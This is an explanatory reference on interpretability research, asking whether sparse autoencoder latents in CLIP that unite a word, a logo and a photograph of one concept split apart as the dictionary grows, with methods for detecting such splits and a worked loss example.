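# Whether sparse autoencoder features that unite a word, a logo and a photograph split apart in larger dictionaries

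## Units that respond to a word, a logo and a photograph of one thing

Some image-recognition networks contain units that respond to a concept in different visual forms. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI described such units among the neurons of a model called CLIP. One responds to a photograph of someone in a Spider-Man costume, a comic-book drawing of the character and an image of the printed word "spider". Much of the later work on the insides of networks uses a different kind of unit, the latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations, the numbers it computes for each input, from a few active latents out of many. Researchers choose the number of latents. In language models, one latent of a small SAE often has several narrower counterparts in a larger SAE, and the same could happen to a latent that unites a word, a logo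 and a photograph.

The word "depiction" stands below for the way an image shows a concept: written word, logo, drawing or photograph.

### CLIP and its two encoders

CLIP is short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built it from two networks and trained them together. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a text encoder turns a caption into a vector, and a linear projection at the end of each encoder places both vectors in one shared space. The match between an image $I$ and a text $t$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

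$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\|M_{\text{image}}(I)\|_2\,\|M_{\text{text}}(t)\|_2}$$

The training data were 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each step the researchers fed in a batch of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs and computed the similarity of all $N \times N$ image-text combinations. The loss falls as the $N$ true pairs become more similar and the $N^2-N$ false pairs become less similar. It depends only on which text as a whole belongs to which image, so the encoders don't need to preserve the exact words of the caption. A photograph of the costume, a page of the comic and a poster bearing the name will often have similar captions, so giving all three images similar vectors lowers the loss.

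A written word can enter CLIP by two routes. If "spider" is typed as a caption, it goes through the text encoder. If it is printed on a sign in a photograph, it goes through the image encoder as a pattern of pixels. Radford and colleagues list optical character recognition among the tasks that CLIP learned during training. Because the image encoder also processes printed words, a word, a logo, a drawing and a photograph all produce activations in the same layers of the same network, where researchers can compare them directly. An image and its caption go through different encoders, and the loss is designed to pull their outputs together, so results on image-caption pairs are only indirect evidence of how the image encoder treats different depictions.

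### The neurons of 2021

A 2005 letter in *Nature* described human neurons that respond to one person, such as the actress Halle Berry, in photographs, drawings and images of the written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) presents a counterpart in CLIP, neuron 244 in the penultimate layer of a mid-sized version of the image encoder. It responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to drawings of him, to spider-themed icons, and to the text "spider". The paper contrasts it with a face-detecting neuron from Inception v1, an older image classifier, which responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

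Each layer has thousands of neurons, so Goh and colleagues first surveyed them quickly. For each neuron, they looked at the dataset images that activated it most, synthetic images optimised to activate it (feature visualisation), and the English words that activated it most when rendered as pictures. The rendered words matter most here because they separate the written name from any object that usually appears beside it. The researchers judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%).

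"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" examines a few neurons over their whole range of activation. The researchers collected about 650 images for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, and a labeller sorted them into categories without seeing the activations. More than 90% of the images that drove the neuron above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. It also responded more weakly to people close to him, such as Mike Pence. The researchers therefore thought of these neurons as the visual version of a topic, which is looser than a detector for a single person or thing.

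This is good evidence that single neurons can respond to different depictions of the same thing, but weaker evidence of how evenly they do so. Goh and colleagues point out that their plots show a neuron's precision (how many of the images that activate it belong to the concept) and not its recall (how many images of the concept activate it). A neuron that missed half of all Spider-Man drawings could therefore still look precise. The article also has little detail on logos. It names a family of brand neurons, but its detailed sections cover people, emotions and regions of the world.

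The layer also retains information about how a thing is depicted. Goh and colleagues found neurons for art styles, which distinguish drawn, rendered and photographed images, and a few typographic neurons that respond to spelling. Two images of different printed words had a cosine similarity of about 0.98, mostly because both showed black text on a white background. The researchers subtracted the average over 10,000 rendered words to remove this shared component before comparing meanings.

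In a later, more controlled test, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) classified CLIP's neurons by what activated them. For *Color in Visual-Language Models*, they rendered 11 colour names in fonts of 10 other colours on backgrounds of the 9 remaining colours, 495,000 images in all. Some neurons responded to a colour name whatever the font colour. A smaller number responded to one colour as a name, a font colour and a background. Colour is a simple property, and a coloured background is not a logo or a photograph of an object. Still, the test shows that one image encoder can have both word-only units and units that respond to word and appearance for the same kind of concept, before anyone trains an SAE on it.

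The best evidence in the 2021 work that the rest of the network uses the overlap between word and object comes from what Goh and colleagues called typographic attacks. They wrote "pizza" eight times over a photograph of a chihuahua, and CLIP classified the picture as pizza with 83.7% confidence. They chose some of the words by looking through the neurons. One neuron responded to waste containers (and to necklaces) and also to the word "trash", and overlaying "trash" on 1,000 test images changed the predicted class to waste container in 95.4% of cases. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's announcement of the finding, describes a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and "$$$", and text that activates it can make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. These errors are consistent with a shared unit, but they would also occur if separate units for the word and the object both raised the score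 of the same caption, so the attacks alone do not show how the encoder stores the concept.

Another 18% of the sample of 50 neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. One combined Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. A neuron that responds to both a word and a photograph could therefore, in principle, combine two separate features. A concept may also have no neuron of its own. CLIP can often recognise photographs of San Francisco, yet OpenAI reported no San Francisco neuron and supposed that the information lies along a direction across many neurons, or in some more complex shape.

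The usual explanation is superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define it in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the model represents, typically as a direction in activation space. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more than $d$ features, some of their directions must overlap, which makes individual neurons a poor guide to the features.

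### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train an SAE to recover those directions without labels. It takes one activation vector $x$ of length $d$ at a time. In the versions of CLIP that cut an image into patches, this can be the vector for one patch or for an extra token whose output represents the whole image. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas for two common types of SAE.

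The encoder comes first. It subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, multiplies by a matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ with one row for each of the $n$ latents, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The result $z$ has $n$ entries, one activation per latent. The decoder then rebuilds the input from them:

$$\hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

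Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of one latent, the vector that this latent adds to the reconstruction, in proportion to its activation. Training adjusts all the matrices and offsets to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute activations times a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most latents to zero on any given input. It has a side effect, since it also shrinks the activations that ought to stay large. The TopK version avoids this by keeping the $k$ largest values and setting the others to zero:

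$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2$$

*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes the procedure as selecting $k$ of $n$ vectors and rebuilding the input as their weighted sum.

The researcher therefore chooses two main settings. Dictionary size, $n$, is the number of directions available over the whole dataset. Sparsity level is the number of latents that may be active on one input. In the TopK version $k$ sets this number directly, and in the other version $\lambda$ controls it indirectly. With a larger $n$ at the same $k$, each image still gets only $k$ latents, but they can fit that image more closely. Some latents stop activating during training, so the number in use can be smaller than $n$. Gao and colleagues cite an SAE of 34 million latents in which only 12 million remained in use.

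Neither loss has a term for meaning or depiction. An SAE learns one latent for the word, the logo and the photograph of the same thing (a cross-depiction latent) only if that helps it rebuild activations with few latents. The same is true of three separate latents. Simple mathematics can describe how the balance between these two outcomes changes with dictionary size, and researchers have already trained SAEs of several sizes on CLIP's image encoder.

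### Splitting and absorption

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "feature splitting" in *Towards Monosemanticity* for the replacement of one latent in a small dictionary by several narrower latents in a larger one. They trained SAEs of several sizes on the 512 neurons of a small language model and compared the results. Their clearest example was base64, a way of writing arbitrary computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 512 latents had a single latent that was active on all base64 text. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three for base64, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

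Of the three latents, one preferred letters and another preferred digits. The latent for digits made another digit much less likely to come next. Bricken and colleagues traced this to how the model splits text into tokens. Two digits in a row would normally form one token, so a lone digit suggests that the next character is not a digit. The third latent puzzled them until they noticed that the strings that activated it decode to ordinary readable text. In this case, the larger dictionary drew distinctions that the smaller one had blurred, and these correspond to different predictions by the model.

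Other splits come closer to separating depictions of the same thing. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined SAEs on a language model and found one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that begin with a capital "L". They did not regard this as a defect, since both latents are easy to identify and either description may be useful. Because the result comes from text, it provides little evidence about whether an image encoder's latents would divide between a name and a photograph.

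Chanin and colleagues were more worried about feature absorption, in which a broad latent stops activating on inputs that a narrower latent has taken over. In their example, a latent for "starts with S" activated on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for that word supplied the missing information. A latent that responds to a word, a logo and a photograph of one thing could likewise stop activating on the logo because a narrower latent had taken it over, yet still appear intact if tested only on words and photographs.

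If a small SAE has a latent like the Spider-Man neuron, a larger one might split it by content, with one latent for spiders and another for Peter Parker, each still responding to words, drawings and photographs. Or it might split it by depiction, with one latent for the printed name, one for drawings and one for photographs. One can measure which of these happens.

A split by depiction would be harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features" that an unlimited dictionary would return, and that a smaller dictionary gives an approximate summary of it. On that view, a split would mean that the model had separate features for the word and the photograph all along, and that the small dictionary had merged them. But Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly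 by scattering latents densely through the space, with no structure. In that limit every concept splits, including any that the model treats as one, so a split alone is not enough to show that the united concept was an artefact. Some of the evidence has to come from outside the dictionary, for instance from each latent's effect on the model's output, which the SAE's training does not use.

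## How to tell that a latent has split by depiction

Suppose a small SAE on CLIP's image encoder has a latent for French cars. A researcher tests it with 100 photographs of the cars from the side, 100 images of the makers' logos and 100 images of the makers' names in print. Half of each set is for Renault and half for Citroën, and the logos have no lettering. The latent fires (has an activation above zero) on 90 photographs, 80 logos and 70 words. The researcher then trains a larger SAE on the same layer. The table gives invented counts for five possible outcomes for the latent.

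| | Photographs | Logos | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small SAE:** original latent | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| **Persistence:** one similar latent | 91 | 79 | 72 |
| **Split by depiction:** latent A | 88 | 5 | 2 |
| latent B | 4 | 78 | 3 |
| latent C | 1 | 6 | 69 |
| **Split by content:** latent D | 45 | 40 | 36 |
| latent E | 44 | 39 | 33 |
| **Coexistence:** broad latent | 90 | 80 | 69 |
| narrow latent | 0 | 62 | 1 |
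| **Absorption:** broad latent | 89 | 11 | 68 |
| narrow latent | 0 | 70 | 1 |

Latents A, B and C are a split by depiction. Photographs make up 93% of the images on which A fires, logos 92% for B, and words 91% for C. D and E have almost the same mix of depictions as the original latent, which suggests a split by content. The researcher has to check image by image that one fires on Renaults and the other on Citroëns, because two near-copies of one latent could both fire on the same 45 photographs. With 100 images per depiction, chance can shift a count by five or ten, which is enough to explain the gap between 36 and 33 but not the one between 88 and 5.

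Coexistence and absorption differ only in whether the broad latent still fires on the logos. Absorption can also turn into a split by depiction. If another narrow latent took over the words as well, the broad latent would fire only on photographs, and the result would look the same as A, B and C. SAEs of intermediate sizes could show whether the broad latent stopped firing on the depictions one at a time.

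Researchers often interpret a latent from the few inputs that activate it most, which could mislead them here. Suppose latent D activates between 5 and 10 on photographs and between 1 and 3 on logos and words. Its top 40 images would then all be photographs, and D would wrongly appear to be the product of a split by depiction, even though it still activates on all three.

Top images also don't show which related images a latent misses. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports how reliably latents fire on new texts that resemble their known examples, for SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 2B. The average was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. If image SAEs behave the same way, a latent in a large dictionary will miss more related images than its top examples suggest. This is a reason to count activations over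 a fixed, labelled set.

### Following decoder directions

A large SAE has thousands of latents, so the researcher first has to find the candidates. The easiest way is to compare decoder directions, which lie in the same space for two SAEs on the same layer. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with text embeddings, vectors that an OpenAI model computed from the abstracts of about 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 computer-science papers. They focused on three TopK SAEs, with 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents. For each latent in a larger SAE, they found the latent in a smaller one with the most similar decoder direction, measured by cosine similarity.

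Some latents persisted. One for O-type stars had a counterpart at every size, with cosine similarities above 0.98. A latent for periodicity also recurred at every size, but narrower latents appeared alongside it, including one in the largest SAE for near-periodic signals from blazars, a type of active galaxy. This is the pattern labelled "coexistence" in the table.

The method assigns a parent to every latent, even one with no true parent. The largest SAE had latents for luminous blue variables (LBV), Lyman break galaxies (LBG) and Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi models (LTB), and the method traced all three to the smaller SAEs' latent for luminous blue variables. The topics have little in common, and O'Neill and colleagues suspected that the similar acronyms had caused the match. A latent's descendants also depended on whether they traced it from the smallest SAE to the largest directly or through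 the middle one. The two sets of descendants either matched completely or had an overlap of at most 0.6.

With depictions, this kind of tracing could also miss a real descendant. Let $c$ be a direction for French cars and $w$ a direction for printed text, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Suppose that the original latent points along $c$ and the larger SAE's latent for the printed names points along $c+aw$. Their cosine similarity is

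$$\cos(c,\;c+aw)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+a^2}}$$

With $a=1.5$ this is 0.55, while the similarity to $w$ is 0.83. If the small SAE also has a latent for printed text in general, the researcher will trace the name latent back to that one and never connect it with the cars. A large $a$ is plausible in CLIP, where images of different printed words have nearly the same activations.

Comparing directions can also mislead when absorption occurs. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to find the direction for words that start with S. The latent for "short" had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to that direction, about a fifth of the broad "starts with S" latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. A search for high cosine similarity would probably have missed this latent. Yet switching it off had a large effect on the model's ability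 to name the first letter, and the effect vanished when the researchers first removed the S direction from the latent. A similar check on a logo latent would show whether it carries the shared concept.

### Comparing activations

The alternative is to ask whether two latents fire on the same inputs. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use a common measure of this. If $h_j$ and $h_k$ are the activations of latents $j$ and $k$ on an input, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs, then

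$$\rho(j,k)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]}}$$

Activation similarity is 0 if the two latents never fire together and 1 if their activations are always proportional. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that it can differ completely from decoder similarity, even when both SAEs reconstruct every input exactly. Two latents can have the same decoder direction but never fire on the same input, as might happen with a latent for photographs of a car and one for its name. Two latents can also always fire together but have perpendicular decoder directions.

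The same paper works out what a clean split looks like. Suppose that the parent has activation $z$ and that each child has the same activation $z$ on its own part of the inputs and 0 elsewhere. Write $m$ for the average of $z^2$ over all inputs and $m_i$ for the contribution of child $i$'s part. The average product of parent and child is then $m_i$, so

$$\rho(\text{parent},i)=\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{m\,m_i}}=\sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

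If the original latent fired equally strongly on all 240 images and split cleanly, each child's similarity to it would be the square root of that child's share of the images. Children covering 90 photographs, 80 logos and 70 words would score 0.61, 0.58 and 0.54, while two equal halves, as in a clean split by content, would each score 0.71. A cut-off of 0.7 would therefore accept the split by content and reject every child of the split by depiction, although both splits are equally complete. Checking all the candidates together is safer, because the squares of their similarities add up to 1 in a clean split.

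Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport to distribute each latent's energy (its average squared activation) over the latents of the other SAE at the lowest total cost, rather than matching it to a single partner. In the clean split, each child receives its share of the parent's energy. In a simple model of absorption, the fraction that goes to the narrow latent equals the fraction it has absorbed. Both results assume that only the latents involved in the split or absorption are present, but in a full dictionary the energy can also go to any of the others.

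They consider a third comparison, between the changes in the model's output when each latent is switched off. If the rest of the model is linear, the similarity of these changes can't exceed $\rho$ in size. A photograph latent and a name latent that push the output in the same direction would still score zero, because they never fire on the same image. To find out whether they affect the output in the same way, one would have to compare the effects of the two directions themselves.

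Another method requires labels for the concept but doesn't require matching latents between SAEs. Chanin and colleagues train a simple classifier on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on, and treat a jump in accuracy as a sign of splitting. In the car example, accuracy would jump in both cases, because the added latents fire on images that the first one misses. A fires on 95 of the 300 images, and A, B and C together fire on at most 256. D fires on 121, and D and E together fire on at most 237. The classifier detects the split, but the researcher still needs its results for each depiction to tell which kind of split it is.

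### Stitching and meta-SAEs

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested matches by their effect on reconstruction. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304. Across this 128-fold increase, the average number of latents active at a time stayed between 35 and 44, while the average reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. They repeated the comparison with two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

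SAE stitching adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checks how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the latent has added information that the smaller SAE lacked, and it is called novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already supplied that information and the sum now contains it twice. The latent is then called a reconstruction latent, and it has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of joining them. Testing every combination would take too long, so the method sorts latents by their highest decoder similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE, with a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. It then links latents above the threshold to their counterparts and exchanges each linked group as a whole.

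Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its similarity to its nearest neighbours was only about 0.3. The smallest SAE's error was 0.59 higher when this latent was active than when it was inactive. For the SAE that had the latent, the difference was 0.29. Adding all the latents at or below the similarity threshold reduced the smallest SAE's error by almost 10%. Some of the reconstruction latents were close to several latents in the smaller SAE, which doesn't fit the idea that one parent simply divides into children.

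For the French cars, one would remove the original latent from the small SAE, add A, B and C, and measure the error separately on photographs, logos and words. If the three replace the original latent, the error should stay level or fall on all three sets. An average over a large collection could hide a failure on the printed names, which may be rare in it. The test's weak point is its similarity threshold, because the name latent with a similarity of 0.55 in the calculation above would count as novel and join the small SAE without replacing anything, even though it shares a direction with the original latent. Leask and colleagues found that decoder and activation similarity agree well when decoder similarity is above 0.5, with a coefficient of determination of 0.87 between their two smallest SAEs. This is less reassuring for latents near or below 0.5, which may well include the products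 of a split by depiction.

Their other method, the meta-SAE, is used to find parts that latents share. It is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 latents on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE, and it used about four of its latents for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E, among others. To test the decompositions, they gave a language model descriptions of the parts and asked it to pick the matching latent out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

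A meta-SAE might break A, B and C down into one common part for French cars plus a part each for photographs, badges and print. This would link the three even if no pair of them had a high cosine similarity. But the meta-SAE for GPT-2 explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so a meta-SAE could miss a common part that exists. The decomposition may also change with the meta-SAE's own dictionary size and sparsity level.

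### Controls

Two SAEs can learn different latents even when their settings are identical. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed, which sets an SAE's random starting weights. They matched latents one to one and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder weights gave the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. For the language model Pythia 160M, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. The overlap fell as the dictionary grew, so the larger SAEs in a comparison are probably also less repeatable.

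Leask and colleagues, by contrast, found that 94% of latents had a close counterpart in another SAE of the same size. They compared only decoder directions and didn't require a one-to-one match. Their SAEs also used a sparsity penalty, and Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs do. The effect of the seed therefore has to be measured for the SAEs in question. None of these figures comes from an image model.

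Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a way to check whether individual latents recur across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds and calculated, for each latent in one of them, the fraction of the other 95 that had a latent with a similar decoder direction. The average was about 0.75, but most latents recurred in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable latents more often responded to surface form. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of them and for 11% of the stable ones. If the same is true for images, latents for printed names could be among the least repeatable. Although the unstable latents changed from seed to seed, together they spanned much the same part of the space each time, so one run might produce separate latents for logo and word where another produces two mixtures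 of them.

Comparing one small SAE with one large one is not enough to show that dictionary size caused a split, because the difference could come from the random seed. A better test trains five SAEs at each size, each with a different seed. If all five small SAEs had one latent for the word, the logo and the photograph, and all five large ones had a separate latent for each, that would suggest dictionary size was the cause. If both patterns appeared at both sizes, the seed would be the better explanation.

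The sparsity level can also confound the comparison. In O'Neill and colleagues' three main SAEs, $k$ rose from 16 to 32 to 64 along with the dictionary size, so a difference between them could come from either. When they varied one setting at a time, raising $k$ alone also made the nearest matches less similar. Chanin and colleagues found that latents in SAEs with few active latents tend to be precise but miss many cases, while those in SAEs with many active latents tend to catch more cases but be less precise. Using fewer active latents could therefore cut the count for printed names from 70 to 30 with no change in dictionary size.

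The SAEs should also have the same training images, and enough of them. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of text). For one type of SAE, only 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million, although the reconstructions were already nearly as good as the reference's. Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that the latents have settled. The mix of images also matters, because a separate latent for badges or printed names is unlikely to form at any dictionary size if the training set contains almost none of them. The united latent could then appear to persist for that reason alone.

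The test set also needs images without the concept, showing other makers' cars, other badges and other printed words. Latent C fires on 69 of the 100 French names. If it also fires on 65 of 100 unrelated words, it is a latent for printed text, and the original latent has not split by depiction, which requires each narrower latent to keep the concept. The words should vary in font, colour and background, as they did in Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell's test of colour names. Otherwise a latent for black letters on white could be mistaken for a latent for the names.

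## Why small dictionaries merge depictions and large ones divide them

A small example shows how the balance between one shared latent and several separate ones changes with dictionary size. The example and its numbers are invented for this reference.

### A worked example

Suppose an image model represents a concept by a direction $c$ and adds a further direction for the depiction. The activation for depiction $k$ is

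$$x_k=c+0.5\,d_k,\qquad k=1,2,3$$

for photograph, logo and word. All four directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The term $0.5\,d_k$ is the depiction offset, the part of the activation that differs between depictions of the same concept. The three depictions are equally common. The SAE has no bias, its decoder directions have length 1, and its loss on one input is

$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+2\lambda\sum_j z_j,\qquad \lambda=0.05$$

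If one latent with direction $w$ fires with activation $z$, this becomes $\|x\|^2-2z(w\cdot x-\lambda)+z^2$. The lowest point is at $z=w\cdot x-\lambda$, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}=\|x\|^2-(w\cdot x-\lambda)^2$$

If several latents with perpendicular directions fire together, each one subtracts its own square. Here $\|x\|^2=1+0.25=1.25$ for every depiction.

A single merged latent has the lowest loss when it points along the average of the three activations, $c+\tfrac16(d_1+d_2+d_3)$. This average has length $\sqrt{1+3/36}=1.0408$, which is also the value of $w\cdot x$ for each depiction. The latent therefore fires at 0.9908, and the loss is $1.25-0.9908^2=0.268$.

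With one latent for the concept and one for each offset, two latents fire on every image, with activations $1-0.05=0.95$ and $0.5-0.05=0.45$. The loss is $1.25-0.95^2-0.45^2=0.145$.

A latent dedicated to one depiction points straight along $x_k$, which has length $\sqrt{1.25}=1.1180$. It fires at 1.0680, and the loss is $1.25-1.0680^2=0.109$.

| Arrangement | Squared error | Activation penalty | Loss per image |
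|---|---|---|---|
| One merged latent | 0.1692 | 0.0991 | 0.2683 |
| Concept latent plus offset latent | 0.0050 | 0.1400 | 0.1450 |
| Dedicated latent for each depiction | 0.0025 | 0.1068 | 0.1093 |

The merged latent does worse than the other two arrangements because it can't represent which depiction is present. The other two reconstruct the activation almost equally well, and nearly all of the difference between them is in the L1 penalty. This penalty grows with the total length of the vectors added together, which is 1.5 when separate latents supply $c$ and $d_k$, but only 1.118 when a single latent represents $x_k$ directly.

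A smaller offset also leaves little to gain from a split. With an offset of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the merged latent has a loss of 0.104, compared with 0.098 for the dedicated latents and 0.105 for the concept latent with its offset latent. Firing a second latent to record the depiction therefore no longer reduces the loss.

TopK SAEs have no activation penalty, so the calculation changes. If two latents may fire per image, the concept latent and the offset latent together reconstruct $x_k$ perfectly, so dedicated latents can't improve on them. If only one may fire, a dedicated latent still reconstructs $x_k$ perfectly, but the merged latent leaves a squared error of 0.167. Real activations contain many other features that also need some of the $k$ active latents, and using one dedicated latent instead of two leaves one more for them. This fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that splitting was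 more frequent in language-model SAEs with fewer active latents.

### Offsets that many concepts share

So far we have put no limit on the number of latents. Suppose there are 100 concepts, each depicted as a word, a logo and a photograph. Merging the depictions requires 100 latents, and giving each depiction its own latent requires 300. The remaining arrangement uses one shared latent per concept plus latents for the offsets, so its total depends on whether concepts share offsets. If the offset for photographs is the same direction for every concept, and likewise for logos and words, three offset latents are enough and the total is 103. If each concept has its own offsets, the total is 100 + 300 = 400.

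When the offsets differ from concept to concept, separate concept and offset latents are never worthwhile, because they require more latents than dedicated ones and still have a higher loss. As the dictionary grows from 100 to 300 latents, the best arrangement therefore goes directly from merged latents to dedicated ones, one concept at a time, until no shared latents remain.

When all 100 concepts share the same offsets, adding three latents reduces the loss from 0.268 to 0.145. This is 78% of the reduction from adding 200 latents so that each depiction of each concept has its own. A dictionary of moderate size therefore does best by keeping one latent per concept, active in all three depictions, and adding general latents for photographs, logos and printed words. The concept latents also become purer because they no longer represent the offsets. Only a dictionary with room for close to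 300 latents would split every concept by depiction.

Real offsets may be a mixture. Suppose an offset has a common component of length 0.4 and a perpendicular, concept-specific component of length 0.3, so its total length is still 0.5. The 103 latents then reach a loss of about 0.196. Splitting one concept into dedicated latents would reduce the loss on each of its images by 0.087, compared with 0.036 if the offsets were fully common and 0.159 if they were fully concept-specific. The pressure to split by depiction therefore rises with the concept-specific component, and the size of that component in CLIP is worth measuring before anyone trains an SAE.

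Splitting also competes with other uses of a latent. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of allocation. If feature $i$ occurs on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and receives $n_i$ latents, the total loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i),\qquad \sum_i n_i=N$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on that feature alone. For features that are simply present or absent, the best use of $N$ latents is one for each of the $N$ most common features.

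In the example with peculiar offsets, the first latent for a new concept saves 0.98 on each of its images, while the two latents needed to split an existing concept save about 0.08 each. Splitting therefore saves more per latent only if the existing concept is at least 12 times as common as the new one. With common offsets, the threshold is about 50 times. Concept frequencies in data are usually very uneven, so an SAE that allocated its latents this way would start to split its most common concepts while many rare ones still had no latent. A test on a few famous brands or characters could then find splits at a dictionary size where most concepts had not yet split.

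### What a merged latent contains

The merged latent in the example is tilted away from $c$ towards the average offset. This reduces its error on every image, but the latent no longer represents the concept alone. A latent pointing along $c$ would have a loss of 0.348, well above 0.268.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this effect hedging. They trained SAEs with a single latent on artificial data made from two perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the latent learned only the more common one. When the rarer feature appeared only in inputs that contained the more common one, and in a fifth of those, the latent also learned part of the rarer feature. Its cosine similarity to the rarer feature was about a quarter of its similarity to the more common one. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't prevent this, because mixing in the rarer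 feature didn't make the latent fire more often.

Hedging can occur even when the features do not form a hierarchy. A positive correlation was enough to cause it when the sparsity penalty was weak. When the features were anti-correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the rarer one. In both cases, an SAE with two latents recovered both features perfectly. Reconstruction error causes hedging when there are too few latents to represent each feature separately.

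Some depictions of a concept are usually more common than others, and a merged latent fits the most common one best. Suppose that in the worked example 90% of the images are photographs, 5% logos and 5% words. The best merged latent has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the photograph activation and 0.82 with the logo and word activations. It still fires on all three, at 1.07 on photographs and 0.87 on the others. The loss is 0.11 on a photograph and 0.50 on a logo or word, but the average is only 0.15 because photographs are so common. Dedicated latents would lower that average by 0.04, a quarter of the reduction when the depictions are equally common, so the merged latent should persist into larger dictionaries. Because it is mostly a photograph latent, tracing its decoder direction into a larger dictionary would probably lead only to the dedicated photograph latent.

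To find hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to a trained SAE, continued training it, and compared it with a copy trained further on the same data without the new latents. If an old latent's decoder direction had included part of a missing feature, it should lose that component once a new latent represents the feature. They measured how far the old directions had moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the movement along random directions. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with between 128 and 65,536 latents, hedging fell with width but never reached zero, and it was far stronger in narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer.

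In one case, researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent fired on style sheets linked in web pages. The old latent that lost most of its component in the new latent's direction had tracked the HTML attribute those links use. One could run the same experiment on CLIP by adding latents to a small image SAE and checking whether a latent that unites word, logo and photograph loses a component in the direction of photographs. Such a loss would mean that the concept had begun to separate from its depiction, even though the concept latent remained.

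### Why a narrow latent disturbs a broad one

Suppose the small dictionary has a latent along $c$ that fires on all depictions, and a larger one has room for another latent for this concept's logos. The new latent could point along the logo offset and fire together with the broad latent, which would give a loss of 0.145 on logos. Or it could point along $c+0.5\,d_2$ and fire on logos in place of the broad latent. This second arrangement, called absorption, would reduce the loss on logos to 0.109, with the same number of latents and the same behaviour on photographs and words.

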